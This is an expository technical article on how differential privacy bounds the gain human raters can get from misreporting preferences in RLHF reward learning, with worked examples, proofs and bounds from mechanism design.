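# Differential privacy as a way to make human raters approximately truthful in reward learning

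## Strategic raters, reward models and differential privacy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models, above all large language models, on people's judgements of their outputs. Human raters compare pairs of responses. A statistical procedure turns the comparisons into a reward model, which scores any response, and further training pushes the language model towards responses that score well. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect the result of a computation. In *Intro to Differential Privacy for Game Theorists, and Digital Goods Auctions*, Roth (2014) traces the definition to work by Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues in 2006. He credits Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar with observing, a year later, that such a limit also weakens the motive to lie.

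Raters can have that motive if they care how the finished model behaves. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with two raters and two candidate responses. We can illustrate it with responses that differ in brevity and politeness. Response A scores 1/2 on both, while Response B scores 3/4 on brevity and 0 on politeness. Rater 1 values only brevity, Rater 2 values only politeness, and the training method picks the response with the highest total reward. If both raters report honestly, A wins with a total of 1 against B's 3/4, and Rater 1 gets a utility of 1/2.

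Now suppose Rater 1 pretends to dislike politeness as much as they like brevity, by repeatedly picking the ruder of two equally brief responses. Rater 1's reported reward for A drops to 0, the totals become 1/2 for A and 3/4 for B, and B wins. Rater 1's real utility rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and Rater 2's falls from 1/2 to 0. Rater 1 was honest about brevity and lied only about politeness, which they don't care about. The lie worked because one person's labels were enough to change which response won.

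Limiting each rater's influence might remove the reason to lie, though economists more often use payments to encourage honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that raters may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated, and points to older schemes that pay people for truthful answers even when nobody can check them. A large part of the appeal of limiting influence is that it needs no payments. To judge whether it works, we need to know exactly how a rater's label reaches the model.

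### From comparisons to a policy

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard pipeline, which begins with a collection of prompts. For each prompt $x$, the existing model generates two responses, $y$ and $y'$, and a rater marks the better one. That mark is the label, a single bit.

The usual statistical account of labels is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each response has a reward $r(x,y)$ and that the rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability

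$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

When two responses have equal rewards, the rater picks each half the time. When the rewards differ by 1, the rater picks the better response 73% of the time, and when they differ by 3, 95% of the time. Stronger preferences therefore produce more consistent labels, so a rater can exaggerate a preference without ever picking the response they like less.

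Most theory also assumes that the reward is linear, $r_\theta(x,y) = \langle \theta, \phi(x,y)\rangle$, where $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of $d$ numbers describing the response and $\theta$ is a list of $d$ weights. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, 2023) suggests getting $\phi$ by removing the last layer of a pretrained language model and using the output of the layer before it, so that $\theta$ takes the place of the last layer's weights. If training also changes the layers underneath, $\phi$ no longer stays fixed, and theorems about linear rewards hold only approximately.

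Next comes the fit. Suppose $k$ raters each label $m$ pairs, which makes $n = km$ comparisons. Maximum likelihood chooses the weights under which the observed labels are most probable. Writing $y^+$ for the response that the rater preferred and $y^-$ for the other, this amounts to minimising

$$\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log\Big(1 + e^{-(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-))}\Big).$$

Differentiating the training loss shows that each comparison pushes $\theta$ in the direction $\phi(x,y^+) - \phi(x,y^-)$, scaled by the probability that the current weights give to the opposite label. If the current weights put the reward gap at 3, the scaling factor is about 0.05 for a label that matches their prediction and 0.95 for one that contradicts it. Surprising labels therefore change the weights most, which is desirable when raters are honest but also makes a well-chosen lie effective.

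The last step turns rewards into behaviour. A policy $\pi$ is the model's rule for choosing responses, that is, a probability for each response to each prompt. Training seeks a policy with high average reward but subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$, usually the model as it stood before this stage:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big).$$

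The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. In the ideal case, the solution is $\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$. The parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward influences training, and Halpern and colleagues point out that a large $\beta$ magnifies small errors in the reward. If the reference policy produces two responses equally often and one has a reward 0.1 higher, the new policy chooses that response over the other 52.5% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 99.3% of the time with $\beta = 50$. A rater who can shift a reward by 0.1 may therefore have almost no effect or almost completely determine which response the policy chooses, depending on $\beta$.

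### What counts as a truthful report

Raters in this literature care about the policy. The reward model is only a step on the way. Kleine Buening and colleagues define the utility of rater $i$, whose true weights are $\theta_i^*$, as the average reward that the policy earns by that rater's own standard:

$$J_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_{\theta_i^*}(x,y)\big].$$

A truthful report is a set of labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model with the weights $\theta_i^*$. To misreport, a rater picks some other weights $\tilde\theta_i$ and labels as a person with those weights would. The prompts and responses stay as they are, so labels are the only thing a rater can falsify. A learning method is strategyproof if no rater can raise their expected utility by misreporting, whatever the others report. It is approximately truthful, with slack $\eta$, if no rater can raise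 it by more than $\eta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\pi_{\text{lie}})\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\pi_{\text{honest}})\big] + \eta .$$

The phrase "whatever the others report" makes this a demanding standard, because honesty has to be (nearly) the best choice for Rater 1 no matter what Rater 2 reports. One reason to accept a small positive $\eta$ is that exact strategyproofness can greatly reduce average welfare, as Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved.

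Another way to pursue a small $\eta$ is to measure it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews neural networks that learn to run auctions. Designers of these networks estimate regret, the most that a bidder could gain by lying, and train the network to keep it low. The estimate comes from a computer search for profitable lies. A weak search misses some of them, so a network can look safe in training and still fail when a bidder finds a lie that the search missed. A bound that follows from the definition of differential privacy does not depend on such a search.

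Kleine Buening and colleagues define honesty over the probabilities of a rater's choices, so an honest rater who slightly prefers one response should sometimes pick the other. A rater who picks the preferred response every time counts as misreporting, because their labels match those of someone with a much stronger preference. The definition is meant to distinguish strategic lying from a rater merely correcting the noise in their own labels. This is a reasonable choice, but few raters would recognise it as a description of honesty.

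It also assumes that the rater has a preference to report, and no incentive scheme can elicit a true preference from someone who has none. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many labels express no settled opinion, and that people often make up a preference on the spot from cues in the question. Removing the most inconsistent raters from existing data flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

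Sometimes a rater's own preference is the wrong thing to ask for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes between raters who extend the designers' judgement, raters who provide evidence about some fact, and raters who have their own authority as representatives of the public. The definition above fits the third role best. A contractor who applies a company's guidelines is honest if they apply them faithfully, whatever they would like the model to do.

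### How existing methods reward a lie

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that two published methods for learning from raters who disagree are not strategyproof. Pessimistic Social Welfare, the method in the opening example, maximises total reward while using cautious estimates. MaxMin-RLHF maximises the utility of the worst-off rater, and the same trick works against it. Suppose the responses are still A and B, but Rater 2 now gives brevity and politeness a weight of 1/2 each. If both raters report honestly, the method picks A, which gives each of them 1/2, because B would give Rater 2 only 3/8. If Rater 1 again feigns a dislike of politeness, A appears to give Rater 1 nothing. B then looks better for the worst-off rater, so the method picks B and Rater 1 gets 3/4 instead of 1/2.

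In the worst case, a single lying rater can do nearly as much damage as is possible. In the construction used by Kleine Buening and colleagues, the liar overstates a preference on a feature that nobody cares about. A numerical example has eleven raters and three features.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.990 | 0 | 0 |
| Response B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.995 |
| True weight, Rater 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
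| True weight, each of the ten others | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rater 1's false report | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With honest reports, response A has a total reward of 10 × 0.1 × 0.990 = 0.990 and response B has 0.1, so A wins. Rater 1 gets nothing from A. Because B scores high on feature 3, Rater 1 claims to care only about that feature. This raises B's reported total to 0.995, slightly more than A's, so B wins. The true total falls from 0.990 to 0.1, and Rater 1 gains 0.1. If the 0.1 in response B is replaced with a smaller value and the other scores are adjusted to match, the lie still works and the true total can be made as close to zero as one likes.

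This is a worst-case proof, and its example is sensitive to the numbers chosen. The ten honest raters each care only a tenth as much as the liar claims to. If they had cared as much as the liar claims to, A's total would have been 9.9 and the lie would have failed by a wide margin. The proof also assumes enough data to recover every rater's reported weights exactly. It shows that these methods offer no general protection, and that one rater's report of a strong preference about something irrelevant can outweigh a majority with weak preferences. It provides no evidence on how often real raters try this.

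Unlike these two methods, ordinary RLHF pools all the labels and fits one reward model. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, found the problem there too. They proved that pooled reward learning, if it can give each response any reward, ranks responses by the average probability that a response beats another one. This is the same ranking that a Borda count would produce, and that voting rule has long been known to be vulnerable to tactical voting.

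For example, five raters judge four responses, a, b, c and d, and a response earns a point each time a rater prefers it to another. Three raters rank them a, b, c, d, and the other two rank them b, a, c, d. Response a wins with 13 points to b's 12. If one of b's two supporters falsely ranks c and d, which have no chance of winning, above a, then a loses two points and b wins 12 to 11.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, identified a simpler way to manipulate pooled RLHF, in which raters exaggerate their preferences. In their setting, rewards are linear, the deployed model faces the same distribution of paired choices as the raters did, and it reproduces the raters' pooled choices on average. If labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, a rater always benefits from overstating the strength of their true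 preferences, and the benefit grows the more they overstate it. For example, an honest rater with a reward gap of 1 between two options picks their favourite 73% of the time. By picking it every time, they raise their contribution to the model's choices from 73% to 100%.

The rater's gain from exaggerating is certain but can be very small. If the rater is one of a thousand with equal weight, the exaggeration moves the model's choice by 0.27/1000, or about 0.03 percentage points. A large pool of raters therefore limits the gain from this kind of lie even without differential privacy.

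Wojtowicz and colleagues also showed that pooled RLHF becomes strategyproof if every rater always picks the response they prefer, because raters then cannot exaggerate the strength of their preferences. In their setting, the model chooses between each pair of responses in proportion to the votes, so a false vote on one pair can only hurt the person who casts it. In the Borda example, all five raters had firm rankings but could still gain by lying, because the method selects a single winner and a vote about c can decide the contest between a and b. Policies trained with a large $\beta$ are closer to the Borda example. A rater usually has no influence on the outcome but occasionally decides it, and a limit on influence would have to prevent those occasional cases.

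### Differential privacy

Let $M$ be a randomised learning method, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one unit. The method is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta .$$

The privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ limits the factor by which any probability can change. The parameter $\delta$ is a small extra allowance, which many methods set to zero. The condition applies to $D$ and $D'$ in either order, so it limits decreases as well as increases.

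The designer chooses the unit of data that differential privacy protects. Roth protects everything one person submits. Chowdhury and colleagues protect a single label, reasoning that the prompts and responses are usually public already and only the rater's choice is sensitive. This decision strongly affects incentives, because a rater who wants to steer a model will usually use more than one label to do it.

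For a sense of scale, go back to Rater 1 and suppose that the unit is everything Rater 1 contributes. A private method with $\delta = 0$ picks response B with probability 0.20 if Rater 1 is honest. The most that any lie can raise this to is

$$\varepsilon = 0.1: \quad 0.20 \times e^{0.1} = 0.221$$
$$\varepsilon = 1: \quad\;\;\, 0.20 \times e^{1} = 0.544$$

At 0.1 the lie barely registers. At 1 it can more than double the chance of the result that Rater 1 wants.

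Differential privacy needs noise, because a method without randomness can satisfy the definition only if it ignores the data. In the opening example, the method picked A for certain after honest reports and B for certain after the lie, so the probability of B went from 0 to 1. No finite $\varepsilon$ allows that unless $\delta$ is 1, which would make the promise empty. The simplest noisy method is randomised response, which Chowdhury and colleagues apply to preference labels. It keeps each label with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ and flips it otherwise. With $\varepsilon = 1$, it keeps a label 73% of the time and flips it 27% of the time, and the ratio of those two probabilities is exactly $e$.

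Three standard facts about differential privacy do much of the work when one applies it to RLHF.

The first is post-processing. Any computation that starts from a private result and does not go back to the data is at least as private as that result. If the reward model is private, so is every policy trained on it, however aggressive the training and however large the $\beta$. This matters because raters care about the policy, while the noise is usually added to the reward model. Post-processing no longer guarantees privacy if a team also fine-tunes the policy directly on the responses that raters preferred, or uses the same comparisons to choose between finished models, because both steps go back to the data.

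That case falls under composition. When several private computations use the same data, their privacy parameters add up. The reason is that the probability ratios multiply: $e^{\varepsilon_1} \times e^{\varepsilon_2} = e^{\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2}$. The $\delta$ terms add up too. A company that refits its reward model every month on the same comparisons, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ each time, has reached 1.2 by the end of the year. (Sharper accounting exists for long sequences of computations, but simple addition is always safe.)

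Roth notes that if $g$ raters change their reports together, group privacy limits the change in any result's probability to a factor of $e^{g\varepsilon}$. If $\delta$ is not zero, $\delta$ also grows, somewhat faster than in proportion to $g$. The same calculation applies to one person who supplies many separately protected labels. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ per rater, one liar can raise the probability of a favoured result by up to about 10%, while ten raters who agree on a lie could multiply it by up to about 2.7.

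## Why a private learner leaves little to gain from lying

A rater whose labels decide between two closely matched policies is in the same position as a bidder whose bid sets the price in an auction. *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (McSherry and Talwar, 2007) studied auctions of digital goods, where the seller can make unlimited copies at no cost and wants the single price that brings in the most money. Suppose three bidders value a program at 1, 0.8 and 0.6. The best price is 0.6, because all three buy and the seller earns 1.8. If the lowest bidder bids only 0.55, the best price falls to 0.55 and that bidder pays 0.05 less. Roth (2017), in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, points out that the best price always equals somebody's bid, and that bidder has a strong reason to lower it.

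McSherry and Talwar proposed drawing the price at random with a differentially private method, so that no single bid could change the probability of any price by much. Their argument doesn't depend on anything about prices, so we can replace bidders with raters and prices with policies.

The idea that people without influence have nothing to gain from lying is older than differential privacy. Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, trace it through decades of economic work on large auctions and exchange markets. Some of that work bounds only the participants' average influence or the number of influential participants, which still allows one rater to have a large influence. Differential privacy is a worst-case condition, so it limits every rater's influence.

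### The theorem and its proof

Let the privacy unit be everything that one rater contributes, and hold the other raters' data fixed. Let $D$ be the dataset in which Rater 1 labels honestly and $D'$ the one in which Rater 1 lies. Write $u(o)$ for Rater 1's utility from outcome $o$, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the method $M$ is $\varepsilon$-private with $\delta = 0$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[u(M(D'))] - \mathbb{E}[u(M(D))] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon} - 1 .$$

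Avigad (2008), in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, a set of lecture slides on McSherry and Talwar's paper, gives the theorem in this form. The proof takes a few lines:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[u(M(D'))] &= \sum_o u(o)\,\Pr[M(D') = o] \\
&\le \sum_o u(o)\, e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D) = o] \\
&= e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}[u(M(D))].
\end{aligned}$$

The first line is the definition of an expected value. The second applies the privacy condition to each outcome separately, which is valid because $u(o)$ is never negative. The third moves the constant outside the sum. Subtracting $\mathbb{E}[u(M(D))]$ from both sides leaves a gain of at most $(e^{\varepsilon}-1)\,\mathbb{E}[u(M(D))]$, which is at most $e^{\varepsilon}-1$ because utility is at most 1.

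For $\varepsilon$ up to 1, $e^{\varepsilon}-1$ is less than $2\varepsilon$, which is why Pai and Roth (2013), in *Privacy and Mechanism Design*, call a private method $2\varepsilon$-approximately truthful. Roth's 2014 notes have $\varepsilon$ in place of $2\varepsilon$. The privacy condition also works in the other direction, so honesty earns at least $e^{-\varepsilon}$ times what the lie earns. The gain is then at most $1 - e^{-\varepsilon}$, which is always below $\varepsilon$. (The same symmetry means that honesty can't earn much more than a lie does, which Nissim and colleagues count as a serious weakness.)

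Under the Bradley–Terry model an honest rater's labels are random, so there is no single honest dataset $D$. But the theorem's bound holds for every possible set of honest labels paired with every possible set of false ones, and therefore also on average. That is enough for approximate truthfulness as Kleine Buening and colleagues define it, with slack $\eta = e^{\varepsilon}-1$. The theorem also covers lies that their definition leaves out, including self-contradictory label patterns that no set of reward weights would produce.

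### A tighter bound

Privacy limits how much a lie can raise the probability of outcomes Rater 1 likes or lower the probability of those Rater 1 dislikes. The proof above uses only the first limit. Since the probabilities of all outcomes add up to 1, using both limits gives a better bound.

Take any set $S$ of outcomes. Let $p$ be its probability when Rater 1 is honest and $p'$ its probability after the lie. The definition of $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-privacy, applied first to $S$ and then to everything outside $S$, gives

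$$p' \le e^{\varepsilon} p + \delta, \qquad 1 - p \le e^{\varepsilon}(1 - p') + \delta .$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $1 + (p'-p) \le e^{\varepsilon}\big(1 - (p'-p)\big) + 2\delta$, and solving for the difference gives

$$p' - p \;\le\; \frac{e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + 2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1} .$$

With $\delta = 0$ the right-hand side equals $\tanh(\varepsilon/2)$, which is close to $\varepsilon/2$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. *Picture the Epsilon* (2026) uses the same formula to estimate how private an image-processing method is. *Minimax optimal differentially private synthetic data for smooth queries* (2026) extends the formula to datasets that differ in several entries, as happens when a group of raters lies.

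The largest possible value of $p' - p$, over all sets $S$, is the total variation distance between the two distributions, and it also limits the gain in expected utility from a lie. A rater whose utility is 1 for the outcomes in $S$ and 0 for the rest gains exactly $p' - p$. If utilities can take any value from 0 to 1, the lie raises the probability that utility exceeds any given threshold $t$ in that range by no more than the total variation distance. Expected utility is the average of those probabilities over all thresholds, so it can't rise by more than that distance.

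Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, derived the same limit in a different way. Applied here, their argument involves an observer who sees the finished policy and guesses whether Rater 1 lied. The observer can wrongly accuse an honest rater or wrongly trust a liar. Under $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-privacy, the probabilities of these two mistakes add up to at least $2(1-\delta)/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, and the total variation distance is 1 minus the smallest sum that any observer can achieve. Rater 1 therefore has little to gain from a lie that even the best observer could hardly detect from the policy.

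No tighter bound holds for every private method, because randomised response reaches this one. If a single label chooses between two policies and $\varepsilon = 1$, changing that label can raise the probability of choosing one of them from 0.27 to 0.73, and the difference of 0.46 equals the bound.

The three bounds compare as follows when $\delta = 0$. Each entry is the most a rater could gain by lying, on a scale where the best and worst outcomes are 1 apart.

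| $\varepsilon$ | $e^{\varepsilon} - 1$ | $1 - e^{-\varepsilon}$ | $(e^{\varepsilon}-1)/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 1.72 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 6.39 | 0.86 | 0.76 |

The original bound exceeds 1 once $\varepsilon$ passes about 0.7, which makes it useless because nobody can gain more than 1. The tight bound is always below 1, but at $\varepsilon = 2$ it still allows a rater to gain three quarters of the distance between the worst outcome and the best by lying. A small $\delta$ matters very little, since at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it adds only about $0.95\,\delta$ to the bound.

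### Choosing between policies with the exponential mechanism

McSherry and Talwar's paper also introduced the exponential mechanism, a general way to pick one outcome privately from a list. Each outcome $o$ gets a score $q(D,o)$ that depends on the data. The sensitivity $\Delta$ is the most that one rater can change any score. The mechanism then picks each outcome with probability

$$\Pr[o] \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\, q(D,o)}{2\Delta}\right).$$

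This is $\varepsilon$-private because changing one rater's data moves no score by more than $\Delta$, so each exponential changes by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon/2}$. The sum that turns the exponentials into probabilities also changes by at most that factor, so each probability changes by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$.

Now let $k$ raters vote on two candidate policies, P and Q, and let each policy's score be its number of votes, $n_P$ or $n_Q$. One rater can change either score by at most 1, so $\Delta = 1$ and

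$$\frac{\Pr[P]}{\Pr[Q]} = e^{\varepsilon (n_P - n_Q)/2} .$$

If one rater switches from Q to P, the margin $n_P - n_Q$ grows by 2 and the log-odds of P grow by exactly $\varepsilon$. The probability of P changes most when the switch turns a one-vote defeat into a one-vote win. It then rises from $\sigma(-\varepsilon/2)$ to $\sigma(\varepsilon/2)$, an increase of $\tanh(\varepsilon/4)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function used in the Bradley–Terry model.

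Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 100 of 101 raters split evenly. The last rater can move the probability of P from 48.75% to 51.25%. Under plain majority rule, the same rater would move it from 0% to 100%. The drawback of the private learner is that a clear but modest majority can lose. A policy needs a lead of about 60 votes to win 95% of the time.

The vote bound $\tanh(\varepsilon/4)$ holds for the exponential mechanism with any number of policies and is about half the general bound for private methods. *Practical Differentially Private Top-$k$ Selection with Pay-what-you-get Composition* (2019) explains why the mechanism is more stable than its $\varepsilon$ guarantees. A rater can multiply one outcome's probability by nearly $e^{\varepsilon}$ only by raising that outcome's score and lowering all the others, which leaves the other probabilities about the same. Randomised response instead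 allows one probability to rise by the full factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ while another falls by the same factor.

*Bounding, Concentrating, and Truncating* (2020) states this more exactly, using the logarithm of the ratio between each outcome's new and old probabilities. In any $\varepsilon$-private method these logarithms lie between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, a range of width $2\varepsilon$, but for the exponential mechanism they fit in a range of width $\varepsilon$. The bound follows from splitting the policies into those that the lie makes more likely and the rest. The odds between the two groups change by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, just as in the two-policy vote, so the probability of the first group rises by at most $\tanh(\varepsilon/4)$. This is the same as the general bound for an $\varepsilon/2$-private method. *Optimal Differential Privacy Composition for Exponential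 Mechanisms and the Cost of Adaptivity* (2019) likewise models the mechanism's symmetric case as randomised response with parameter $\varepsilon/2$.

In a majority vote between two policies, nobody gains by voting for the one they like less. Nissim and Xiao, in *Mechanism Design and Differential Privacy*, make this point about a majority vote with random noise added to the count. Whatever the noise, a vote either makes no difference or helps the candidate it is cast for. Privacy limits each voter's influence in such a vote, but voters couldn't gain by lying even without it.

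Raters can gain by lying when they report how much they like each option. In the opening example, Rater 1 got Response B chosen by pretending that Response A was worthless to them. Suppose each rater reports a number between 0 and 1 for each response, so that $\Delta = 1$, and the exponential mechanism with $\varepsilon = 1$ picks the response.

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Honest totals (A: 1, B: 0.75)}: &\quad \Pr[B] = \sigma(-0.125) = 0.469 \\
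\text{After the lie (A: 0.5, B: 0.75)}: &\quad \Pr[B] = \sigma(0.125) = 0.531
\end{aligned}$$

The lie now raises the chance of B by 0.062. Rater 1 values B 0.25 more than A, so the lie gains Rater 1 about 0.016, compared with 0.25 without privacy. If Rater 1 also overstates the value of B, reporting 0 for A and 1 for B, the gain rises only to 0.023.

With only two raters, the mechanism protects against lies by choosing almost at random. Response A wins only 53% of the time, even though it has the higher honest total. With a thousand raters, 500 of each kind, the honest totals are 500 and 375, the exponent is 62.5, and A wins almost every time. One lie reduces the exponent to 62.25, which has practically no effect on the outcome. A larger pool therefore makes the result more accurate without giving raters more to gain from lying.

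### What the theorem assumes

McSherry and Talwar's guarantee holds for any utility function, so the designer doesn't need to know what any rater wants, and a rater's preferences over policies don't have to fit a linear reward. The guarantee also holds if the other raters lie, copy each other or answer at random, and even if Rater 1 knows exactly what they reported, because the proof compares two datasets that differ only in Rater 1's data.

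Exact truthfulness is much harder to get. Nissim and colleagues cite the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which states that when preferences are unrestricted, any non-trivial truthful rule makes one participant a dictator. Economists often use payments to avoid this result, and Pai and Roth stress that very few exactly truthful methods exist without them.

The theorem does assume that utility is bounded. The scale from 0 to 1 is a matter of units, but the distance between a rater's best and worst outcomes has to be finite, and the bound grows in proportion to it:

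$$\text{gain} \;\le\; (u_{\max} - u_{\min})\,\tanh(\varepsilon/2).$$

The privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ limits how much a rater's lie can change the probabilities of different outcomes, so the value of lying also depends on the rater's stakes. Suppose a rater stands to earn \$1 million if the model recommends a certain product. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a lie could be worth up to about \$50,000 to that rater. At the same $\varepsilon$, a rater who has no financial interest and would like the model to be a little more polite has almost nothing to gain.

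A common assumption in the linear reward model is that every response's feature list $\phi$ has length at most 1 and every rater's weights have length at most some number $W$. Rewards then lie between $-W$ and $W$, and a rater can gain at most $2W\tanh(\varepsilon/2)$ by lying, which is about $W\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small.

Rewards of this kind can be negative, and Roth warns that the multiplicative version of the theorem then fails. Suppose a rater gets 1 from one policy and −1 from another, each with probability 1/2, so that her expected reward is 0. The multiplicative bound would limit her expected reward from lying to a multiple of 0, which is still 0, but a lie could bring her a small gain. Nissim and Xiao handle utilities between −1 and 1 by splitting them into positive and negative parts, which gives a bound of $2(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$ on the gain from lying. The total variation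 argument depends only on the width of the range, so it gives $2\tanh(\varepsilon/2)$ without splitting. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this lowers the bound from 0.21 to 0.10.

The theorem also assumes that a rater's labels affect what the rater cares about only through the private computation. Suppose a company pays raters a bonus each time they agree with the majority. The bonus depends directly on the label, not on the private reward model, so a rater who prefers the unpopular response loses the bonus by choosing it, and making $\varepsilon$ smaller won't help. The same problem arises if the company uses agreement scores to decide which raters to rehire, or gives the raw comparisons to another developer whose model the raters also care about. A flat fee per comparison avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the labels.

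The one exception, which Roth proves, is that part of the outcome can depend directly on a person's own report if honesty is already the best choice for every possible private result. McSherry and Talwar's auction works this way. The private method sets the price, and each bidder then buys if their own bid is at least that high. An honest bid leads to the right purchase at any price, so the auction as a whole stays approximately truthful. A bonus for agreeing with the majority does not meet this condition, because a rater who honestly reports a minority opinion loses the bonus even if the reward model never changes.

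### From the reward model to the policy

A policy trained on a private reward model has the same privacy guarantee, by post-processing. The incentive bound can also be shown directly. Let $\hat\theta$ be the private reward weights, and let $v(\hat\theta)$ be Rater 1's expected utility from the policy the company trains on them. However complicated the training is, $v$ is a function of $\hat\theta$ with values between 0 and 1. The theorem holds for every such function, so the bound applies to $v$.

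This works even when $\beta$ is large and the policy reacts sharply to small differences in reward. Suppose the estimated reward gap between two responses is −0.05 if Rater 1 is honest and 0.05 if Rater 1 lies, and the policy always picks the second response when the gap is positive and the first when it is negative. Without noise, the lie switches the policy's choice from the first response to the second.

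Suppose that no rater can move this gap by more than 0.1. To make the estimate private with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the company can add noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetric distribution with a sharp peak at zero. The required scale is $0.1/0.1 = 1$, and the noise then exceeds any positive value $z$ with probability $\tfrac12 e^{-z}$. The policy picks the second response with these probabilities:

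$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Honest}: &\quad \tfrac12 e^{-0.05} = 0.476 \\
\text{After the lie}: &\quad 1 - \tfrac12 e^{-0.05} = 0.524
\end{aligned}$$

The difference is 0.049, just under the limit of 0.050. The policy still favors one response as strongly as before, but in this example the noise is about twenty times as large as the gap, so which of the two responses it favors is close to random. With more raters, each one would move the estimate less, so less noise would be enough to stay under the limit.

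Yang-Zhao and Ng (2024), in *Privacy Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Population Processes*, rely on the same property when controlling a simulated epidemic. They add noise to the counts of healthy and infected people before the learning algorithm sees them. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can then use the noisy counts without weakening the privacy guarantee. RLHF with a private reward model has the same structure.

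### Why incentives demand less than privacy

A small total variation distance makes lying unprofitable but, as *Picture the Epsilon* notes, does not imply differential privacy. Suppose a company picks one of a thousand raters at random and adopts whichever policy that rater asks for. A single rater can change the probability of any policy by at most 1/1000, and has no reason to ask for anything but their favourite. But if only one rater would ask for a certain policy, its adoption reveals that rater's request. The policy's probability is zero without the request and 1/1000 with it, which no finite $\varepsilon$ allows when $\delta = 0$.

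*Total Variation Meets Differential Privacy* (2023) treats a method's total variation as a separate quantity to report alongside $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. A designer who cares only about incentives could use total variation alone.

The privacy requirement can also be weaker because raters value a policy by their average utility over many responses. This average has the same expected value as the utility of one response drawn at random, so it is enough that a lie barely changes the distribution of each individual response.

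Ordinary RLHF can meet this condition without added noise, because the randomness in sampling a response already provides privacy. The ideal policy, $\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$, has the form of an exponential mechanism, with the reward as the score and the reference policy as the starting probabilities. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF*, use this to prove that if one change in the data moves every reward by at most $\Delta_r$, a single sampled response is $2\beta\Delta_r$-private.

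We can combine their result with the bound for the exponential mechanism. If Rater 1 can move every reward by at most $\Delta_r$, and the value of each response to Rater 1 lies between 0 and 1, then the gain from lying is at most

$$\tanh\!\left(\frac{2\beta\Delta_r}{4}\right) = \tanh\!\left(\frac{\beta\Delta_r}{2}\right),$$

however many responses the model serves. With $\Delta_r = 0.1$, the limit is 0.05 when $\beta = 1$ and 0.99 when $\beta = 50$. So the guarantee is useful for a policy that stays close to the reference model and almost worthless for one that pursues reward aggressively. At $\beta = 50$, the rater's effect on the rewards would have to shrink to 0.001 to bring the limit down to 0.025.

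More data shrinks that effect. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the comparisons cover every direction of the feature space well enough, changing one label gives a privacy parameter of

$$\varepsilon_0 = (2 + 2e^{2W})\,\frac{c\,\beta\, d}{n}$$

for a single response, where $c$ is smaller when the coverage is better. With $W = 1$, $c = 1$, $\beta = 10$, ten features and 100,000 comparisons, $\varepsilon_0$ is about 0.017, so changing one label moves the probability of any set of responses by less than 1 percentage point. The formula is very sensitive to $W$, though, and at $W = 3$ the same calculation gives about 0.81. A thousand features instead of ten would require a hundred times as many comparisons.

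The proof assumes that training finds the ideal policy exactly. If training instead finds a policy that gives every response a probability within a factor of $e^{\hat\varepsilon}$ of the ideal, the privacy parameter grows by $2\hat\varepsilon$. This condition is hard to check for a large language model because there are far too many possible responses.

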